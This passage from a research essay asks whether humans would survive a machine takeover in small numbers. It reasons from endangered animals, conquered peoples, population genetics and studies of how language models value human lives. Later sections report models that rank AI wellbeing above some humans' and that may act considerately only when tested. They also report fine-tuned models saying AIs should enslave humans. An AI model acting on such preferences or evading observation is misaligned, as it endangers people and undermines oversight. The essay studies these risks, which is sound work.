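The European bison and Przewalski's horse, a wild horse from Central Asia, come closest among animals to the full scenario, because almost all of them were lost and the few that remained were kept by people who had no economic need for them. Both disappeared from the wild in the twentieth century, but zoos and private collections still held a few, bred them, and eventually released some of their descendants into reserves.

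But most of the collectors acquired their animals, or their animals' ancestors, before anyone knew they would be the last of their species. If the zoos had waited until each species was nearly gone in the wild, they might have found none to save. A machine that came to value humans only after its industry had spread over the Earth could also find none left, unless it already held some people for another reason.

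Great apes are humanity's closest living relatives, but kinship does not guarantee their safety. Many people admire them and pay to protect them, while others still clear their forests.

### Bees, cattle and dogs

Humans may be useful to machines in some way that nobody has yet thought of, as bees turned out to be useful to humans. If bees in 10,000 BC could have reasoned, some might have foreseen that humans could one day be able to wipe them out. They would have been wrong to expect it to happen, because people turned out to need pollinators and now have good reason to keep hives alive.

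Bees are safe in this story because people have no cheap substitute for them. If small robots could pollinate an orchard for less than the price of renting hives, farmers would have much less reason to look after bees. Soares makes the same argument about cows. People haven't yet learned to turn the matter in a cow into something they want more, and he thinks cattle numbers might collapse if people learn to grow meat in laboratories. Since a superintelligence would be far better than people at inventing substitutes, being useful would probably protect humans for less time than it has protected bees.

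Being able to communicate with machines might help humans survive. People don't employ ants, partly because they can't explain a job to them. If ants understood instructions, a plumber might hire a few to inspect the inside of a pipe, but he would stop once he could buy an ant-sized robot that did it better.

People also tend to keep useful animals in large numbers. Cattle make up 38% of the weight of all mammals, while the aurochs, the wild species they descend from, died out in the seventeenth century. A machine that needed humans the way people need cattle might keep billions of them alive, rather than a small population, and breed them for its own purposes.

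People who imagine a gentler future usually compare humans to dogs. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* forecasts that AI is much more likely to domesticate humans than to exterminate them, just as humans turned wolves into loyal companions. It argues that any AI clever enough to want to survive would know that it needed people. Without them, server bills would go unpaid, squirrels would chew through cables and cooling fans would break. An attack on humanity would also provoke sabotage and perhaps generations of guerrilla warfare. The AI would do better to reward human supporters and let everyone else come to depend on its services, as they now depend on motorways and phones.

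The point about cables and fans is a modern version of Butler's 1863 argument, and it fails in the same way once robots can do the repairs. The point about dependence is stronger. It holds even if machines don't need people, as long as people want what machines offer, and it is a believable account of how humans could lose power without a war. But it doesn't explain why the human population would shrink. Dogs depend on people, and there are far more dogs than wolves. Our World in Data accepts an estimate of about a billion dogs, which together would weigh as much as all the world's wild land mammals.

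Domestication changed the animals too. Over thousands of years, people bred dogs to be obedient and to look the way their owners liked. A keeper that was fond of humans might change them in the same way, and more quickly. If the resulting creatures were different enough from people today, neither Soares nor Greenblatt would count this as human survival.

### The conquest of the Americas

Tens of millions of people lived in the Americas when Europeans arrived in 1492. Epidemics, enslavement, war, expulsion from their land and habitat destruction then reduced their numbers by about 90–95%, according to *A genomic perspective on South American human history*. Genetic evidence points to a similar loss. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* estimates that effective population size (the size of an idealised breeding population that would lose genetic variety as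 fast as the real one) fell by an average of 90% over 20 generations. The declines ranged from 59% on the Pacific coast to more than 99% among some Mexican peoples.

Scholars disagree about how much of this was due to disease alone. The most widely accepted view, described in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, is that Indigenous Americans were especially susceptible to germs that were new to them. The rival view is that disease worked together with killings, lost infrastructure and falling birth rates. The answer affects how well the comparison fits machines. Machines don't catch or carry human diseases, so if new germs caused most of the deaths, a machine takeover would lack the main cause unless the machines deliberately made pathogens. If the loss of land and food caused many of the deaths, the comparison with a growing machine economy is closer.

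*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) provides the best figures on recovery, based on censuses of Brazil's 238 contacted Indigenous societies. About three-quarters of the societies known at the time of colonisation had died out, and more than 95% of the people had been lost. The surviving societies typically had a recorded low of 108 people. A few apparently recovered from fewer than ten, while others seemed about to disappear, including one group of five and another of four.

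Most of the surviving groups were growing again within ten years of peaceful contact, often by around 4% a year. At that rate, 108 people become about 770 in 50 years (own arithmetic). Some of the groups' growth came from immigration and mergers rather than births. Hamilton and colleagues found no sign that groups recovered faster if contact came later, when medicine was better, or if they lived closer to a town, although they warn that an effect of healthcare could be hard to detect.

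A human remnant might therefore recover without much help from its keeper, as long as it had land and the killing had stopped. But these societies had large families. Survivors with the birth rates of modern Europe would keep shrinking. A remnant with Amazonian birth rates would stay small only if the keeper limited its land or births, since a million people growing by 4% a year would pass eight billion in about 230 years (own arithmetic).

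In North America, governments confined many surviving Native peoples to reservations and often took more of their land later, when settlers wanted it. The Native population of the United States reached its lowest point around 1900 and has grown many times over since, partly because more people now report Native ancestry.

### Peoples who avoid contact

Some peoples still live apart from the societies around them. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries, 95% of them in the Amazon. They know outsiders exist and choose to avoid them, often because earlier contact brought massacre or disease. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people.

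The total of 196 groups mixes two ways of counting. Brazil counts every group separately, even when several probably belong to one people, while the figures for other countries usually combine related groups. Survival International says that a consistent count would be higher. Its figure for Brazil is 124, close to the 114 in *Genetic insights into the peoples who shaped the American continent*. In 2014 Hamilton and colleagues reported only 23 confirmed locations and 47 possible ones. Better monitoring probably explains most of the increase.

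Survival International, a campaigning organisation, warns that almost half of these groups could be wiped out within ten years. This is a judgement about how serious the threats are, because nobody can take a census of people who hide. The threats are easier to document. Logging, mining, ranching and other profit-seeking activities affect 96% of the groups, and logging alone directly threatens nearly 65%.

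Brazil adopted a policy of no contact with isolated Indigenous groups in the late 1980s, after government agents had seen the harm contact did. One of those agents, José Carlos Meirelles, said in 2010 that the people whose land his team had monitored for 20 years had grown in number. The anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert Walker have argued that leaving such groups alone is not safe in the long term, and that carefully organised contact, with doctors present, would be better. Several Indigenous organisations opposed them in an open letter.

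Both sides of that dispute agree that these groups need protection from loggers and miners. Remoteness kept them safe only while outsiders had no use for their forests. Remote villages would be in much the same position after a machine takeover and would eventually need a machine to protect them from other machines.

### How far the pattern carries over

In most of these cases, the stronger party's expansion or a new technology destroyed a large part of the weaker population, and somebody later decided to look after the survivors. The losses were terrible, but most were smaller than the scenario requires. The table applies the same proportions to eight billion people (own arithmetic).

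| Case | Share remaining | Same share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals since the 1850s, by weight | 30% | 2.4 billion |
| US farm horses and mules, 1920–1958 | 13% | 1 billion |
| Indigenous peoples of the Americas after 1492 | 5–10% | 400–800 million |
| Indigenous peoples of Brazil | under 5% | under 400 million |
| US mules, 1925–2007 | 0.5–5% | 40–370 million |

A population of ten million would be about 0.1% of today's. Of the cases here, only the bison and the wild horse clearly fell that far and recovered, and the survivors of both were already in captivity. History therefore gives some support to the claim that humans would survive, but much less to the claim that they would survive in small numbers.

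Even the evidence for survival is weaker than it looks, because survivors are much easier to notice than groups that vanished. The Amazonian groups that typically recovered from a low of 108 people are the ones that lived long enough to be counted, so that figure leaves out the three-quarters that went extinct. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, within 27 years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741. Several other human species, including the Neanderthals, were alive when modern humans began to spread out of Africa. All of them are now extinct, although some of their genes survive in people today. Researchers still argue about how far modern humans were to blame, but if they were largely to blame, the most intelligent rivals they ever met died out because of them, while horses survived.

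Concern for animals and conquered peoples also tended to come late. Almost five centuries passed between the first Portuguese landing in Brazil and the policy of no contact. Whales and Amazonian peoples survived until attitudes changed partly because ships, diseases and settlers took so long to reach all of them. A fast-growing machine economy might overheat the Earth in little more than a decade, which leaves little time for attitudes to change. But machines' attitudes might change faster than those of human societies.

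The protectors in all these cases were human and had human sympathies. People care most easily about other people, and more easily about a whale or a bison than about a beetle. Conquerors and conquered in the Americas could also have children together, so much Indigenous ancestry survives in the mixed populations of Latin America. Machines share no ancestry with humans, but they learn from human writing, which is full of affection for animals and regret about conquest, and a superintelligence might keep some of these attitudes. This is the best reason to think that the comparison applies to machines, but the same writing also records how the conquerors justified what they did.

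Conquered peoples also brought about much of their own recovery. After years of protests by Native fishers, a federal judge ruled in 1974 that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in western Washington to up to half of the salmon catch. In Peru in 2023, Indigenous organisations helped to defeat a bill that would have opened the land of uncontacted peoples to outsiders, while supporters of Survival International sent politicians almost 17,000 emails. These victories depended on judges who felt bound by old treaties and politicians who had to face voters. People under a keeper might have neither. They would be in a stronger position if power were divided among several machines and some of them had reasons to take their side.

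## How small a human population can be and still last

A small population could survive a takeover but die out later from inbreeding, an accident that killed too many people at once, or the loss of skills it needed. The scenario's fourth claim, that the state lasts, therefore depends partly on whether the population is large enough to avoid this. Published estimates of the minimum range from about a hundred people to 44,000.

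### The loss of genetic variety

A child inherits half of each parent's genes, and chance decides which half. In a small population, a gene variant can disappear just because the few people who had it didn't happen to pass it on. The speed of this loss depends on the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is usually smaller than the number of people alive. After *t* generations, the share of the original variety that remains is

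(1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))ᵗ

The 2 appears because everyone carries two copies of each gene. An idealised population of 50 has 100 copies, so any two copies in the next generation have a one-in-a-hundred chance of descending from the same copy, and the population loses 1% of its genetic variety each generation. The table assumes generations of 25 years (own arithmetic) and leaves out mutation, which slowly adds new variants.

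| Effective size | Variety left after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 82% | 13% |
| 500 | 96% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 99.6% | 96% |

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed the 50/500 rule. A population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt to new conditions in the long term. Inbreeding does harm because relatives often carry the same faulty variants, and a child who gets two faulty copies of a gene may be ill or infertile. Frankham and colleagues later argued for doubling both numbers, to 100 and 1,000. According to *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees, an effective size of 100 would limit the total loss of fitness to 10% over five generations. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective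 Population Size* notes that other biologists think the original rule is good enough.

Converting these figures into numbers of people also requires assuming a ratio of effective to actual population size. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an estimate, based on 102 species, that this ratio is about one tenth. At that ratio, the long-term rule requires 5,000 people, or 10,000 after Frankham's revision. The ratio is probably higher for humans, since in many wild species a few males father most of the young. If it is one half, 1,000 to 2,000 people would be enough.

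The rule is also meant for wild animals, which have to cope with new diseases and climates on their own. Farm animals get by with much smaller effective populations because farmers feed them, treat their illnesses and choose their mates. *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* puts the effective size of Swedish Mountain cattle at around 130 and reports that hardly any livestock breed reaches 1,000. Humans under a keeper could probably also last below the long-term threshold, but they would be less able to manage if the keeper ever left.

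How long a population stays small matters more than how small it gets. If a group with an effective size of 50 grew by 4% a year, as many of the surviving Amazonian societies did, it would lose less than 2% of its genetic variety in total, because it would be small for only a few generations. If a keeper held the group at its original size for a thousand years, the group would lose a third (own arithmetic). So a lasting cap on numbers could do more genetic damage than the disaster that left so few people alive.

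### Why the settlement models disagree

Most estimates of how small a human community can be and still last come from people planning voyages to other stars or settlements on Mars. Such voyages and settlements are good models of an enclosure where machines keep humans, since nobody can join or leave. The anthropologist John Moore calculated that a 200-year voyage should start with 150 to 180 people, according to *HERITAGE* (2017), which introduced a computer program for testing such figures.

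Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, used the program to simulate a 6,300-year voyage to the planet Proxima Centauri b. The program follows each person year by year and randomly determines who is infertile, who has children and who dies in an accident. The ship holds 500 people. Women have three children on average until the population reaches 450, and then nobody may conceive until deaths reduce the number. In year 2500, a disaster kills 30% of the people on board. With a ban on inbreeding, 50 founders succeeded in about half of the runs, 68 in at least 94%, and 98 in all of them.

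The 98 people are only the founders, and the community soon grows to more than four times that number. It also needs someone to control births. When the simulated women had a fixed average of two children each, a crew of 150 died out within about a tenth of the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 died out around year 1300. Some people were infertile and couples had only five years to have children, so each generation was smaller than the last. Starting with 14,000 people only delayed the decline, and low birth rates could cause the same slow decline on Earth.

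Marin and Beluffi call 98 founders a lower limit, because their program leaves out mutation, selection and the random loss of variants. The ban on inbreeding can't be complete, because a person's family tree has 128 places seven generations back, so some founders must appear more than once. If the ship's effective size were about 260, the crew would lose more than a quarter of its genetic variety on the way (own arithmetic). That loss might not kill anyone, but it would leave the crew less able to adapt on arrival.

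Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, gets a similar number, 110, for a different reason, by comparing the hours of work a Mars settlement requires with the hours its members have. A lone settler would have to make everything from oxygen to spare parts. In a group, people share equipment and specialise, so each person has less work to do. At 110 people, the work takes less than the 31% of their time that Salotti counts as available, and about half of it is social, such as raising children and health care. He calls the result a rough estimate. The estimate matters little for people whose keeper supplies their food and air, and stragglers on a still habitable Earth would at least not have to make their own air.

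Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, proposes 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of five generations, and recommends 40,000, of whom about 23,400 would be of reproductive age. The number is so large because Smith wants the travellers to arrive in good health after at least one severe catastrophe. In *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* he contrasts this with a crew that would "just squeak by". Random loss of genetic variety doesn't explain the number, since even an effective population size of 50 keeps 95% of that variety for five generations. According to Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014), Smith accepts 10,000 as a minimum, enough to come through a bad epidemic.

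A larger group also brings more rare gene variants, some of which might protect against a future disease. If a variant makes up one in a thousand copies of its gene, a random group of 98 people has only an 18% chance of including it, while a random group of 5,000 almost certainly would (own arithmetic). Most of the gap between 98 and 40,000 therefore comes from different definitions of success. Marin and Beluffi ask whether a closely managed community can avoid dying out, while Smith asks whether it can stay healthy and varied with a large safety margin.

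### What a keeper could do about genes

A keeper could freeze sperm, eggs and embryos, as fertility clinics already do, to preserve more genetic variety than a small living population carries. In 2020, American conservationists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988, hoping to restore variety to a population whose members all descended from seven animals. Samples from 10,000 people would include nearly all the common human variants, and a keeper could reintroduce any that the living population lost. It could also test embryos for dangerous combinations of genes or repair faulty ones.

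Even without stored samples, a keeper could slow the loss of genetic variety by deciding who had children. If every couple had exactly two, the population's effective size would be roughly twice what it would be if family sizes varied at random. Marin and Beluffi cite laboratory work in which rotating mates in a fixed order preserved variety with half as many animals, though they consider doing this with people morally questionable.

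With that much help, genetics would hardly limit how small the population could be, though accidents still might. If all 5,000 remaining people lived in one sealed habitat, a single fire or failed air supply could kill them all, however varied their genes were. Ten separate habitats of 500 would be safer, and the keeper could move a few people or samples between them in each generation.

### How a craft can disappear

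A population can also lose what it knows. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models a craft in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the older generation. Most learners end up worse than the master, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In a large group, somebody will probably surpass the master, and the next generation can copy that person. In a small group perhaps nobody does, so the next generation learns from someone worse, and the craft declines. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

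−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the master, and β is how much learners differ from one another. The craft lasts if *N* is greater than *e* raised to the power (α/β − 0.577). A craft for which α is seven times β needs about 620 learners. If α is nine times β, it needs about 4,550 (own arithmetic).

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Excluding children and assuming that men and women learned different crafts, he estimates 800 to 1,000 learners of each sex. The Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Bone tools became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and later vanished from the archaeological record. Henrich doubts that the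 climate made such tools useless, because people in colder Tierra del Fuego used bone-tipped arrows, nets and sewn capes.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and the history. As far as archaeologists know, bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, and Tasmanians kept making baskets and bark canoes, which were harder. The paper also points out that population size has no effect in the model if children learn only from their parents.

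Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the model only needs people to copy the best some of the time. If they do so in a share *p* of cases and otherwise copy their parents, the whole formula is multiplied by *p*, so skills change more slowly but the number of learners needed stays the same. This answers the objection about parents well, but it doesn't solve the problem with using Tasmania as an example, because the model predicts that the hardest crafts should disappear first, and bone points don't seem to have been among the hardest.

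### Islands and experiments

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, found that larger Pacific island populations had more kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools, and more complicated ones, at around the time of early European contact. They compared ten island groups and counted the working parts of each tool, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored one, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16.

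Collard, one of the critics, had found something similar. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools among 40 societies, and 39% of the variation in the number of tool parts. But Vaesen and colleagues list eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, such as the risk of food shortages, and only two supported population size. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies counted everyone in a group but ignored its contacts with neighbours, from whom people also learn.

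Larger societies may also have better tools because more of their members can specialise in one craft and practise it all day. Vaesen and colleagues raise this as an objection to Henrich's explanation. Both explanations suggest that a surviving population of a few thousand people would have worse tools than a larger one, since it would have fewer gifted pupils and fewer specialists.

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size in an experiment with 366 male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students learned to draw an arrowhead and a more difficult fishing net, then played a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or 16. In each of 15 rounds, a player drew one of the tools, and the computer calculated how much food the tool would catch. Players could then see their teammates' scores and study how one of them had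 made his tool. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that the groups of eight and 16 were the most likely to still be making good versions of both tools at the end.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Other experiments have also produced conflicting results. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found that larger numbers helped among 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people who could study one earlier paper plane built planes that flew further over the generations, while those who could study two or four did not improve, possibly because they had too much to remember. More people produce more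 good ideas, but this seems to help only if learners can identify and learn the best ones. All these experiments were short and used simple tasks, so they are weak evidence about what a society would forget in a thousand years.

### What 5,000 people or a million could carry

The table shows what would be left in a random sample of today's population if people lived for 80 years and kept today's habits. I calculated these numbers from rounded figures.

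| | 5,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of a language that now has 100 million | about 60 | 12,500 |
| Children in each school year | about 60 | 12,500 |
| University students, if half of each year study for four years | 125 | 25,000 |
| Scientific researchers, at one per thousand people | 5 | 1,000 |

Five thousand people could easily keep one language alive if they spoke it to their children. Roughly half of the world's 7,000 or so languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers. But 60 speakers scattered through a mixed town would mostly marry people who spoke something else, and the town would probably settle on one language within a few generations. A random million people would include at least 1,000 speakers of each of the around a hundred languages that now have eight million or more. A language with 10,000 speakers today would have about one left. Survivors might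 not be a random sample, though, and five thousand people from a single valley could preserve a language that a million people from all over the world would lose.

A rare craft would be in danger in the smaller population. If one person in a thousand practises it, 5,000 people include five masters. If each has an even chance of training no successor, there is about a 3% chance per generation that all five fail. Even if the number of masters otherwise always returned to five, the craft would have about a 70% chance of dying out within 40 generations. With 1,000 masters, the danger is negligible.

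People supported by machines could spend far more time on crafts than people do now. If the 3,000 adults in a population of 5,000 each took up one craft, and every craft needed 50 people to be safe from dying out, they could keep 60 crafts going. In a population of a million, 600,000 adults could keep 12,000 going (own arithmetic). Five thousand people with nothing else to do might have a rich musical life, but they couldn't keep up every kind of music that exists.

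Institutions depend on population size in a different way, because many of them need people who don't know each other. A town of 5,000 can have a school, a council and a choir, but it would struggle to find a judge who didn't know the accused, and its 125 students could hardly fill a lecture in most subjects. A million people could support many more institutions, since Iceland, with about 400,000, has a parliament, several universities, a symphony orchestra and a literature in its own language. But Icelanders import most of their machines and medicines and can study abroad. An isolated million would need to make everything themselves or get it from their keeper.

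### Machines as teachers

Good records would prevent the kind of decline Henrich describes. In his model, people learn from the most skilled member of the previous generation, and skill keeps falling because that person is less skilled than the one before. If every generation could learn from a recording of the original master, pupils would still fall short on average, but by the same amount each time. The craft would settle at a somewhat lower level, however few pupils it had.

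Better teaching could also make up for small numbers. If a fifth of the population learns each craft, roughly as in Tasmania, a population of 5,000 can keep any craft for which α is less than about 7.5 times β. For a million people, the limit is about 12.8 times β. Teaching that cut α, the typical shortfall, by just over 40% would therefore help a craft survive as much as a 200-fold increase in population, provided that pupils still varied as much as before (own arithmetic). A machine that watched a pupil's hands and corrected every mistake might well manage that.

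But people also have to want to learn. Henrich notes that when Europeans caught large amounts of fish in Tasmania, the Tasmanians were surprised, disgusted at the idea of eating fish, and repeatedly refused it. Archaeologists disagree about whether their ancestors had ever fished, but the Tasmanians could now have learned how and didn't want to. People born in an enclosure might be just as uninterested in sailing or contract law. A machine could teach them an old language perfectly, but they still wouldn't speak it at home unless their neighbours did.

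An archive of everything humans had ever made would also be far too large for 5,000 people to explore. If even two paper planes were too many for people to learn from, they would need the machine to choose for them, and its choices would largely determine which parts of human culture stayed in use.

People the machines had overlooked would have no such teacher. A few thousand of them might keep enough genetic variety for many centuries, but their knowledge would depend on memory and any surviving books. Their best protection would be contact with other groups, who could supply marriage partners and forgotten skills, but groups that had escaped the machines' notice would probably also have trouble finding one another.

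## Tests of how present AI systems value human life

Researchers can test whether today's AI systems give any weight to human lives, though they cannot test a superintelligence. Even a weak sign of concern would matter, because slight concern could be enough for machines to spare people. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of human writing and are then trained to act as helpful assistants.

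Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. The more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates.

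Kauk thinks these answers probably repeat what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A model can also predict a disaster without favouring it. Because the question combines extinction with disempowerment, a model that predicted a million survivors on a reserve could give the same answer as one that predicted none. There seems to be no comparable test of whether models would choose to keep humanity alive, or how many people they would keep. The evidence on that comes from questions about smaller choices.

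### Choosing between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models by describing two states of the world and making each model choose one, answering only "A" or "B". In one pair, the model could save an OpenAI model from permanent deletion or save a child from terminal illness. They drew the pairs from 500 outcomes, repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

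They then gave each outcome *x* a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, with a mean μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*) to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time (own arithmetic). The choices of larger models fitted this formula better. The largest models chose in a circle (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, but *z* over *x*) less than 1% of the time.

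To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number *N* of people saved, or of healthy years gained, and fitted a curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to a model's utility for each group. Two amounts are worth the same to the model when their curves give the same utility. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives one atheist life. Its utility was also higher for its own wellbeing than for that of a middle-class American, and higher for the wellbeing of other AIs than for that of some people.

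These results are disturbing, but they aren't evidence of indifference, since a life valued at a tenth of another still has some value. Larger models also tended to reject outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, although a few capable ones didn't. More worryingly, the models' values became more alike as the models became more capable. This weakens the hope that several machines would check one another, because if one lacked concern for people, the others might too.

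The shape of the curve could affect how many people survive. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same amount of utility. If a keeper valued whole populations this way, going from one person to ten million would bring 71% of the benefit of going from one person to eight billion (own arithmetic). The keeper would have a strong reason to save some humans and a much weaker one to save the rest. This is only an illustration, because Mazeika and colleagues didn't ask models how large humanity should be.

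### Order, wording and setting

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed there, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns such answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better, which supports their interpretation. But an exchange rate marks the point where a model should be indifferent, which is where the letter affects its answers most. The ten-to-one rates therefore come from fitted curves, not from trades that GPT-4o clearly accepted.

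GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, rephrased them or relabelled the options. The task the model was doing when it had to choose mattered more. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices to five models, either as standalone questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

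The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two settings, and human life was among the less stable subjects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

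Trhlik and colleagues also found that for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This finding can't be used to correct the ten-to-one figure directly, because their rate is a ratio of two utilities, while Mazeika and colleagues converted utilities into numbers of lives. Still, that much variation makes any precise value for a life look doubtful.

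For human survival, the models' stable overall ranking of outcomes matters more than the unstable rates at which they trade one outcome for another, because slight concern for humans only has to outweigh the tiny gain from not sparing them. World events such as nuclear war and mass extinction had the most stable ranks. But none of these questions required a model to weigh humanity against a billionth of its own resources.

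Forced choices also leave out most of what a keeper could do. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave models and people four options instead of two. When the models were advising someone, the extra options shifted their choices away from freedom much more sharply than they shifted people's choices. A keeper could confine humans instead of killing them or leaving them alone, and a test with two options might miss that. Models may also lack a settled order of values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), only GPT-5.2 came close to ranking seven moral principles consistently, and it didn't do so across every set of stories.

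### From choices to conduct

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had chosen. They ranked each of seven models' preferences among policies and among saving the lives of people from different countries and religions and of animals of different species. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which prize was on offer.

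| First version compared with second | Share of decided comparisons the first version won |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort, or no plea | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize for a harmful cause, or no stated cause | 40.5% |

A result of 50% means no difference, so at 51.2% the models worked about equally hard whether the prize was something they had ranked high or low. They could have done better work, because a simple plea improved it. This is strong evidence that a model's stated ranking needn't motivate it, but the uncertainty runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the test could have missed a small effect. The models also did worse work for harmful causes, perhaps because their training had discouraged helping with them.

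Other tests have found stronger links between preferences and conduct. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models persisted for different lengths of time at a task that led to a donation, depending on who would receive it. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the models avoided tedious ones. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. These preferences were about work, not people, but they suggest that a future system's preferences could have more influence on what it does.

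Questions may also make models look kinder than they are. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering one-off questions than when playing strategic games.

A model may also recognise a test, since a bare question about which of two worlds it prefers hardly resembles ordinary use. Developers train models to give acceptable answers to moral questions, too. For both reasons, a model's choice of the sick child over another model's survival reveals little about what it would do if it controlled a power grid and believed nobody was watching. A machine that could tell tests from real situations might be considerate only in tests, and Matolcsi's offer wouldn't work on it.

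### How models treat animals

People would be to a superintelligence roughly what animals are to people, so a model's attitude to animals is a rough check on how it treats less capable beings. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), most models scored slightly lower than the average person on a questionnaire measuring how much they favour humans over animals. They still valued animals less than humans, and farmed animals less than pets. They seemed to care less about species as such and more about cognitive capacity, which would usually favour humans.

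Valuing lives by mental ability protects people as long as no other being is more intelligent. A superintelligence that applied this standard could rank humans about where pigs rank now. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), 21 of 28 models played a game as if AI opponents were more rational than human ones. A model that considers humans less rational doesn't necessarily value their lives less, but it could if it values lives by mental ability.

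Models value pets and farmed animals differently, which suggests that they have picked up human habits along with human sympathies. How a machine treated the humans it kept would depend partly on whether it thought they were more like pets or farmed animals.

### Training that turned models against people

An AI model's concern for people may be easy to damage. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues gave models a little extra training, called fine-tuning, on code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AIs should rule or enslave humans.

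Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the same flawed code had an educational purpose, which removed most of the effect, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The misalignment therefore seems to have come more from the apparent intention to deceive the user than from the code itself, although the educational version also caused some misalignment in some later experiments.

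How often this happens depends on the model and the training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training on insecure code increased GPT-4o's misalignment by 13 percentage points on a general test and by 23 points on a test of deception. But among 12 models with freely available weights, only two very large ones showed the effect consistently. Bad advice can affect much smaller models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), more than 95% of OLMo 3 7B's answers were aligned before fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, and more than 40% were misaligned afterward.

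Later work traced the effect to characters that models learn from human writing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". The texts that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally dubious characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened similar patterns in aligned models, which then gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Misaligned models behaved almost normally again when the researchers adjusted these patterns. The web pages that best matched the patterns included many stories about villains and domination.

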